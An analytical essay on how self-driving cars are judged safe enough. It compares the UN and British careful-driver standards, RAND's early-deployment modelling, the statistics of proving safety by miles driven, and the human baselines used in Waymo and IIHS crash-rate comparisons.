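As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026, which under the treaty gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The June vote was enough to establish the separate global regulation, but that regulation binds manufacturers only where a country puts it into national law.

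The guidance on the careful driver will probably arrive even later. Its latest version is dated 13 November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. Authorities may have to apply the clause for about two months without agreed guidance on what it means.

### Three standards for Britain

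Britain had been debating the same question since before the UN vote. In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They had consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
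- overall, safer than the average human driver.

The last of these is close to a simple positive risk balance. A machine could injure fewer people than average drivers do and still fail to match a careful driver, or one who never causes an accident, because it sometimes hits cyclists whom a careful driver would have seen.

The no-fault standard has a different weakness. Impatient drivers may hit a car from behind if it hesitates too long at roundabouts. Those drivers would usually be to blame, so the car could meet the standard even though a careful driver would have had fewer of these collisions. But the standard is extremely strict about the car's own mistakes. A good driver may never cause an accident, but a large fleet drives more than many people do in their lifetimes combined and will almost certainly cause some.

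Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The Law Commissions recommended requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard.

The government of the day then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions. The 39% is therefore not a measure of support for a stricter standard.

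### The two aims of the Act

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The second is that road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles on the roads than without them.

Only the safer-roads aim requires a positive risk balance for the whole population. It compares the country's roads with and without automated vehicles, so the result depends on which drivers the vehicles replace, how many extra trips people make and how other drivers react. The careful-driver aim compares an automated vehicle with a hypothetical careful driver, whether or not the vehicles replace such drivers.

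An invented example shows how the two can differ. Human drivers cover 1 billion miles a year and seriously injure 100 people, or 10 per 100 million miles. Careful and competent drivers would injure 6 per 100 million miles. Automated cars replace average drivers for 200 million of the miles, in which those drivers would have injured 20 people. The remaining human drivers still injure 80.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
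|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | 8 | 5 |
| Miles taken over from human drivers | 200 million | 200 million |
| Extra miles by people who used to take the train | 0 | 300 million |
| Serious injuries the machines cause | 16 | 25 |
| Serious injuries on all roads (100 without machines) | 96 | 105 |
| Careful-driver aim | Fails | Meets |
| Safer-roads aim | Meets | Fails |

Machine A is worse than a careful driver but better than the people it replaces, so fewer people get hurt. Machine B is the better driver, but it draws so many passengers from the railway that road injuries rise. This requires Machine B to drive more than twice the miles it took over from human drivers, which is unlikely in the first years but possible once rides are cheap.

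The table measures road safety by the total number of people hurt. The government's road safety strategy does the same, with a target of 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries by 2035. Measured per mile, Machine B would improve road safety, because its 105 injuries are spread over 1.3 billion miles. An official who wanted to report success could choose the per-mile measure.

An even worse machine could meet the safer-roads aim. One that injured 12 people per 100 million miles would be more dangerous than the average driver, but it would save lives if most of its customers would otherwise have driven home drunk. It would not meet the careful-driver aim, so it would be kept off the road. This would protect other road users from a bad machine but leave some drunk drivers at the wheel.

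### Testing behavior instead of counting crashes

The government's draft principles, published on 17 June 2026, set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act also allows a higher one. A vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" before it may go on the road without a human monitoring it, and the principles will guide the transport secretary in deciding whether it can. UN type approval is a separate check on the vehicle and its manufacturer.

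Most of the ten principles describe conduct that a test could examine. The vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and keep within its design limits. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has already helped to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

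The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer overall. Both steps can fail. As with Machine B, the roads could become more dangerous even if the machines are very good. Good behavior is also weaker evidence of a good safety record for a machine than for a person, because an automated car may drive well and still have a fault that no human has. If a bug makes a car swerve once in every 100,000 miles, a 1,000-mile assessment will miss it about 99 times in 100. Testers can search for such faults more efficiently in simulation and on tracks, but only if they think to include the conditions that trigger them.

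Some respondents had suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance on a par with the safest drivers. The government gave several reasons for refusing:

- Britain has no large fleets of self-driving vehicles, so statistically significant results are unlikely in the short to medium term.
- Crash rates differ between types of road, and local data are often thin.
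- Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons less reliable.
- Collision figures arrive after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the decision to authorize them.

These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorization, but weaker reasons to have no numerical target at all, because the Act also requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year. That assessment will cover both aims, and nobody can tell whether the roads have become safer without counting crashes and estimating how many would have happened without automated vehicles.

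Principle 6, one of two that go beyond behavior, is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This addresses risk transfer, which neither aim of the Act mentions. But the wording is looser than the government's explanation, which says that safety gains should not come at the expense of any group. A vehicle that lowers total injuries but hurts more pedestrians clearly fails the standard in the explanation. Under the principle, its maker could argue that the increase is not disproportionate.

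Under Principle 10, data for comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This would prevent a company from relying on a foreign crash record alone, including Waymo's American figures, which the government cites as encouraging evidence.

### Too low, too vague or impossible to measure

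The government asked for evidence in the summer of 2025, before drafting the principles. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations, according to the Department for Transport's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). The organizations included eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups.

Several respondents thought any human benchmark was too low. They pointed out that people expect far more of railways and airlines than of drivers, and some felt a careful driver was an unambitious target given what the technology can do. The government replied that the standard is already above the average driver and that nobody had offered a measurable definition of anything higher. When it asked what a better-than-careful driver would do, many answers described ordinary careful driving. It also worried that a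 stricter British rule would add to the UN requirements and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries.

Delay has a real downside, but its size depends on how many vehicles would fail to meet the higher standard and for how long, and the consultation paper gives no estimate. One respondent added that if automated cars drive too cautiously, drivers behind them may become more aggressive. That would work against the aim of safer roads even if the automated cars never hit anyone.

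Both halves of the UN standard drew complaints about vagueness. Some respondents found "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to use and thought it might conflict with the Act's phrase "acceptably safe". Participants in government workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The list of behaviors helps, but examiners must still decide how much is enough to count as "proactively" or "considerate", as they do when they test human drivers.

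Others doubted that the comparison with human drivers was feasible on the scale required. Some of them proposed judging a vehicle before launch by whether its makers had followed good practice in design, testing and safety engineering, and comparing it with human drivers later, once road data allow. The draft principles follow a similar order, except that they put the vehicle's behavior first. Critics also objected to relying on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and contrasted this with how the state licenses drivers and medicines.

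The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans a separate consultation on how authorization will work. Three weeks after the closing date, Britain submitted a paper on Regulation 185 to the UN drafting group. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the paper identified requirements with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The group that will handle amendments will first meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

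## RAND's argument for early deployment

The British government did not estimate the harm that delay under a stricter standard would cause. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, had tried to do so for the United States in their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. The report remains the main argument for a low safety standard. It compares road deaths if regulators allow automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers with road deaths if regulators wait until the cars are far safer.

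### The model and its results

Under the most permissive policy, Improve10, consumers may use automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. Improve75 and Improve90 set the threshold at 75% and 90%.

The model calculates deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to assume: how fast travel grows, how much ordinary cars improve, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have. If people travel the same distance either way, the core of the calculation is simple:

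Deaths avoided in a year = *D* × *a* × *s*

Here *D* is the number of deaths without automated cars, *a* is the share of miles they drive, and *s* is how much safer they are than the cars they replace.

The researchers ran 500 combinations of assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the main findings. Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all of the combinations in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The advantage could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30, and it exceeded half a million in many of the long-term cases.

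"Every one" refers only to the futures that the researchers chose to explore. The 500 runs are not a random sample of what might happen, and Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the futures.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
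| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones, so faster learning explains little of the gap in lives saved. Most of the gap comes from slow adoption. If 40,000 people a year would die without automated cars, and the cars' share of miles rises linearly to 80% and then stays there, the early launch saves about 840,000 lives and the late one about 430,000, nearly the same ratio as RAND's. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035. The early launch saves more lives mainly because excellent cars are already common by the 2040s and 2050s.

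The argument for launching early doesn't depend on a positive risk balance at launch. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers in 2020 but still became 90% safer by 2035, the same rough calculation shows them causing about 30 extra deaths in the first year and a half, then saving about 834,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ask how to trade small risks now for larger gains later. The German commission's vaccination argument would not justify that trade, because the risk to people on the road in 2020 would go up.

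The bar is also below the safety level of sober drivers. A car 10% safer than the average driver would cause about 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, while sober drivers cause roughly 0.8. Such a car would probably fail Britain's careful-driver standard.

### What has to be true

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster once many people use them, because the software learns from varied roads and weather, and small test fleets gather miles slowly. They found that waiting would lead to few additional deaths only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible. The blog essay *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* supports their view, arguing that safety will improve mostly with miles on real roads, since engineers learn of a car's mistake at once and sometimes have a fix within hours. But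 it concedes that releasing the fix immediately is risky, because changes to complex software often break it in surprising ways.

Companies can also learn from a small fleet before selling cars to everyone, as Waymo did when it opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. This weakens the claim that improvement requires mass deployment, but it has less effect on the case for starting early, because most of the lives saved in RAND's example depend on how soon the cars become common.

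The estimates also leave out public anger. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than any delay. In the rough calculation above, postponing the whole process by a year reduces the number of lives saved by 2070 by about 29,000, or 3.5%. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a permanent halt by more than about 3.5 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but even a small change in public trust could matter more than the delay. Kalra concluded that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and the report ends by recommending a middle ground, although its title suggests a firmer conclusion.

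Groves argued that developers could use early deployment to improve the technology if people accepted that the cars would make some mistakes. Experience since then has not been encouraging. In *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023), written at the end of the year Cruise lost its California permit, Koopman said that the industry's strategy of telling critics it was busy saving lives had failed catastrophically. Koopman added that the companies had less than a tenth of the miles needed to support the claim statistically.

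The argument's most important assumption is that the cars are safer than human drivers at launch. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, who called the promised reduction in deaths "simply speculation" and expected new risks where automated and ordinary cars share the road. Koopman and Michael Wagner were more precise in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observing that Kalra and Groves vary how much the cars improve after launch but assume that everyone knows exactly how safe they are on the first day. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car is safer than a human driver, and Kalra described finding one as the next problem to solve.

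### How many miles would prove it

The simplest method is to drive the cars and count the deaths. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

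Under the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the death rate after *n* miles with no deaths is about three divided by *n*. That bound equals the human rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles when *n* is about 273 million. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 431 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a nearly identical formula and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

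If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, but even a safer fleet can easily fail this test. Cars 10% safer than the average driver would get that far without a death only about 7 times in 100, and cars 90% safer about 74 times in 100. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive, if some deaths occurred, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is 20% better than human drivers.

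| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. It is 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement in the death rate. For the 10% improvement in RAND's permissive policy, the same formula gives about 51 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would need more than 2,300 years to drive. Kalra helped to write both reports, and together they leave regulators with a dilemma, because the threshold that saves the most lives in the model is almost impossible to verify, and waiting to meet a much stricter one that is easier to verify means more deaths in the meantime.

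Comparing injuries instead of deaths makes the task more manageable, and Waymo has since driven enough miles to attempt it. But official statistics miss many human crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles once unreported crashes are included, so automated cars that report every minor crash could look worse than human drivers even if they are safer. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. At that pace, ordinary traffic becomes 10% safer in a little over four years, long before any test fleet could establish a 10% advantage.

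Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

One objection is that RAND's calculation ignores everything engineers know before the first mile. In a post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argued that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a car is either half as deadly as human drivers or three times as deadly, and its engineers initially see a 10% chance that it is the deadlier kind. That chance falls only to about 8% after 10 million miles without a death, but to 0.7% after 100 million. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 43% after 10 million miles and 6% after 100 million. The researcher accepted that strong claims remain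 hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the initial confidence. A developer therefore has to justify that confidence with something other than mileage.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner's proposal is an attempt to do this. They start from the circular problem that only large-scale deployment can show whether the cars are safe enough for it. Their answer is to keep a positive risk balance as the goal and accept less certainty about it on the first day, in return for stricter obligations afterwards. A developer has to provide four things:

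1. **Validation.** The developer analyzes, simulates and tests the car as far as is practicable. Koopman and Wagner imagine 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. The results should support an expectation that the car is safe enough, even if the uncertainty is large.
2. **Engineering rigor.** The developer follows established safety standards and avoids known bad practices. One is to train the software on the data meant for testing it, which makes the test results look better than they should.
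3. **Feedback from the road.** After launch, the developer tracks warning signs such as near misses and corrects their causes without waiting for several people to die. A small pilot fleet can come first, but the developer still has to expect it to be safe enough.
4. **Safety culture.** The company has to act on bad news. It may not set low standards at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

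The first two replace the mileage record at launch, and the other two are meant to limit the damage if the initial expectation was wrong.

The estimate of the car's safety could be wrong even if the developer tests conscientiously. The main danger is many hazards that are each very rare. A hazard that comes up on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million miles of data. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing from the data, and together those will come up once every 5.4 million miles. If the car handles them so badly that one encounter in ten kills somebody, they alone will cause about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. More simulation will not help much, because the engineers do not know which hazards are missing.

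Monitoring can catch these hazards only if near misses are much more common than serious crashes and have the same causes. That seems likely for a car that brakes late, but less so for a software fault that does nothing for months and then steers the car into a wall. Safety culture is also hard for outsiders to check, and commercial pressure is strongest around a launch. Koopman and Wagner write that what matters most in the end is whether people trust self-driving cars at least as much as human-driven ones. But people can trust a dangerous car, so trust is a poor substitute for a low injury rate.

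The proposal also does not solve RAND's ethical problem. People on the road in the first months bear the risk that the engineers were wrong, while later travelers get most of the benefit.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo says that it reviews any major change before deployment, including safety-relevant software, new areas and new vehicles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that the company uses. As the title indicates, the official standard is the absence of unreasonable risk rather than a positive risk balance, but human drivers enter directly in two of the criteria:

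- **Collision avoidance testing.** Waymo puts the system through simulated and staged conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front of it. It compares the outcomes with those of a reference driver. One that it uses is a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which represents a sober person who is watching the danger. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score.
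- **Predicted collision risk.** Waymo estimates the system's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a benchmark derived from human driving and adjusted to make the comparison fair. The estimate combines real collisions and near collisions with simulations of how they might have gone.

Only the second test, which compares the car's predicted collisions with those of human drivers, is close to a positive risk balance. The first, which compares the car with an attentive driver, is closer to the careful and competent driver standard in the UN and British rules, although it doesn't cover conflicts that the automated car starts itself. A release could have fewer predicted collisions than human drivers and still do worse than the attentive driver in, say, conflicts with cyclists. Both results are also used in a separate review of how the car behaves around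 pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, which could show whether risk has shifted onto them.

Most of the other criteria do not depend on human performance. They cover matters such as hardware faults, cyberattacks, traffic law, unresolved bugs and cars that get stuck and block the road. No criterion formally outranks the rest, and Favarò and colleagues describe the overall judgment as qualitative. So in principle, a release could be approved despite missing its target on predicted collisions, or rejected over a security flaw even if it comfortably outperformed human drivers.

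The people who run each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve the software, refuse it, or set conditions, such as excluding dense fog, releasing it to part of the fleet first, or capping the number of miles in each city. A cap limits the harm from a mistaken forecast. If new software were ten times as deadly as the average driver, it would cause 0.11 expected deaths over a million miles, compared with 11 over 100 million. A million miles is too few to estimate the death rate with any precision, so Waymo has to look for problems in minor collisions and near misses.

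This is broadly similar to a positive trust balance, with testing and engineering discipline before launch and monitoring afterwards. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) likewise describes approval as a prediction that crash data must later confirm. Waymo also uses data from earlier releases where the car's behavior is still comparable, so it does not have to collect all its evidence again after every update. But this works only if the engineers correctly judge what the update has changed.

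The largest difference from a public test is that Waymo sets its own targets and does not include them in the paper, so for now outsiders can see what it compares with human drivers but not how large an advantage it requires. The independent reviewer of its safety case works for the company. Koopman and Widen made a related complaint that the definitions in the carmakers' 2019 white paper seemed to give developers "an outsized vote" on what risk is acceptable. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures to use.

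## Waymo's crash record and the human baseline

Waymo does not publish the targets it sets before a release, but outsiders can check how its cars perform afterwards. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kalra and Paddock had estimated that a fleet would need 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries, so there is now enough driving to test for an improvement of that size. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads.

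### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo (2026) released its figures for those miles on 24 September, and they were still the latest in early December. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The calculation multiplies the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage. For injury crashes, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles:

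3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes

Before rounding, Waymo's published percentages imply 1,024 crashes for human drivers and 183 for its own cars, and 1 − 183/1,024 gives the 82%.

Luck affects these counts, especially the small ones. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes, so the interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. The other intervals below use the same method.

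| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals treat the human rates as exact. Because the human record covers billions of miles, chance adds little uncertainty to those rates, but a mistake in building the baseline could add a lot.

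Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and lists the severity as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If reports later confirmed three of these crashes as serious, the count would double and the reduction from the human baseline would fall to 90%.

The improvement extends to people outside the cars. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected of human drivers, 9 against 65 for cyclists, and 8 against 43 for motorcyclists. The German commission's vaccination argument calls for breakdowns like this, and the risk seems to have fallen for each group. The advantage was largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. It was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169 expected, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

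The result has also been fairly stable. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction in airbag crashes over the first 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. The current figure, from six times the distance and five areas, is 82%. Waymo pools all its software versions, so a bad recent update might not show in the total for a while, but more than four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later.

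### How Waymo builds the baseline

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles is not enough for a valid comparison, because the result also depends on the human benchmark. In January 2024, researchers from Waymo, its rival Cruise, the reinsurer Swiss Re, several universities and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) met to agree on good practice. In *RAVE Checklist* (2024), Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published the resulting fifteen recommendations for evaluating automated vehicles after deployment.

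One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one self-driving car travels 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers travel 750,000, and another travels 500,000 where human drivers travel 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. BMW's target is a distance between collisions, so it can hide this difference.

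Waymo builds its human baseline from police records and official mileage for the counties where its cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because its own rate counts Waymo vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Nationally, people had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the smaller figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

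Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not list untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash does not count.

According to a federal estimate, 32% of human crashes with injuries are never reported to the police. Police records would then include only 68 of every 100 such crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47%. The estimate is national, though reporting probably varies between cities, and Waymo acknowledges that the estimate has no straightforward confidence interval. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

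Robotaxis also go where riders want them, often in dense districts where people crash more. Waymo (2025) therefore divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to human crash rates in the cells where its cars drive most. With data up to July 2024, this raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. If the 29% still holds, the two adjustments have the following effect on the current injury figures:

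| Baseline for injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both adjustments | 1,024 | 82% |
| No reweighting by place | 792 | 77% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| Neither adjustment | 539 | 66% |

Both adjustments are reasonable, so the last row understates Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Even in that row, its cars have about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers. An error in the mileage would matter less. If the cars had driven 10% fewer miles than Waymo reports, the reduction would still be 80%.

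Time of day is harder to adjust for. The official mileage comes as a yearly average, so Waymo cannot match the human baseline to the hours its cars drive. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison understates their safety relative to human drivers.

Waymo has also changed how it counts its own crashes. In October 2024, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, after two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company about the data. This change and a manual review of the crash reports moved eight crashes into the injury total.

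### Which crashes would a person have reported?

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a July preprint from IIHS, which American car insurers fund. It adjusts for the reporting gap by removing the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, and leaves the human police record unchanged.

The researchers started with 977 incidents that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial damage. They discarded incidents that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person was driving. This left 736 with a usable description.

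For each crash, the three authors read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They considered the impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. A complaint of pain usually did not make a crash reportable if the person then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute.

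They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the maybes to be cautious. Of the 159 that remained, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage, so only its rate could go beside the human one:

- Waymo: 64 crashes / 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million

Waymo's crash rate is 68% lower than the average human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The human average reflects where people drive, while more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of 67%.

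The judgment about reporting matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample. Counting only the 25 clear cases gives a crash rate 88% lower than that of human drivers, while counting all 372 gives a rate 83% higher. The **second** comparison is unfair because the human record omits most minor crashes, but it is easy to make from the raw federal data.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the companies had noted police involvement, which was in 68% of the yeses, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. They took this as a sign that they had counted too many crashes against the robotaxis. But there are so many noes that 16% of them is a large number. If the same shares held for Waymo's 372 crashes, police were involved in about 83, and the reduction would be 59%. That figure is probably too low, because police may take an interest in a robotaxi crash that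 they would otherwise ignore.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the exercise with a language model and a written list of criteria. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction would be 61%. Jang also found that companies' accounts often leave out important facts. In 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag, the model returned a "no" because the account did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking a separate airbag field, but they still depended on the companies' descriptions for much of the other information.

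### Why the studies disagree about San Francisco

The IIHS researchers found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, by 3% in the preprint and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, against 1.9 expected of human drivers, which is too little data to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than people there. The San Francisco figure is stronger evidence because it is based on 25 crashes, against 38 expected of human drivers, and its 95% interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 58% reduction.

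In Waymo's own figures, the cities are in the opposite order, with 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The human baseline is the main reason for the reversal.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS study | Waymo | Waymo's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
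| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 5.2 |

Correcting for unreported injuries would make Waymo's figure about 1.5 times as high, enough to explain the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. It would not be enough in San Francisco, where the gap is probably due mostly to geography. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself during the study, and Waymo weights its baseline toward the places where they drive. The IIHS baseline therefore seems too low for those streets. Waymo also says that California police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which would further lower the IIHS figure for all crashes.

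Official mileage figures can also be wrong. Human driving in the San Francisco area reportedly rose by more than a quarter in 2024, although crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Using the 2023 human crash rate as the baseline would change Waymo's 2024 crash reduction in San Francisco from 31% to 48%.

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's headline figure because it accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers. Leaving the city out lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 73%, so a mistake there could change the size of Waymo's advantage but not reverse it.

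IIHS found an 81% reduction in all crashes with injuries, almost exactly the same as Waymo found. The match is partly a coincidence, because two differences between their estimates nearly cancel out. Waymo's rate for its own cars is 2.4 times the IIHS rate, because it counts injuries that people would not have reported, and its rate for human drivers is 2.5 times the IIHS rate.

The studies also share data, since the 50 million miles in the IIHS study are among Waymo's 271.3 million. But they cover different years and places, and the 68% includes crashes without injuries, so neither percentage can be used to correct the other. The IIHS study handles the reporting problem differently, with different likely errors, and still finds a large advantage for Waymo.

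### Sober drivers, newer cars and insurance claims

All these baselines use the average driver, which Waymo defends as the way to measure the technology's effect on roads as they are. But in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company preferred a "nominal safe driver", because a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy.

Waymo's attentive-driver model, NIEON, is one version of that standard. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive, so engineers cannot easily turn the model into a crash rate or calculate a local rate for sober drivers.

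Still, average drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. A careful and competent driver, which is a stricter baseline, would have to be more than 5.6 times as safe as average to beat them. That seems unlikely if Waymo's baseline is roughly right. The 35% reduction in San Francisco would be much easier to beat, since a driver only 1.6 times as safe as average would do better.

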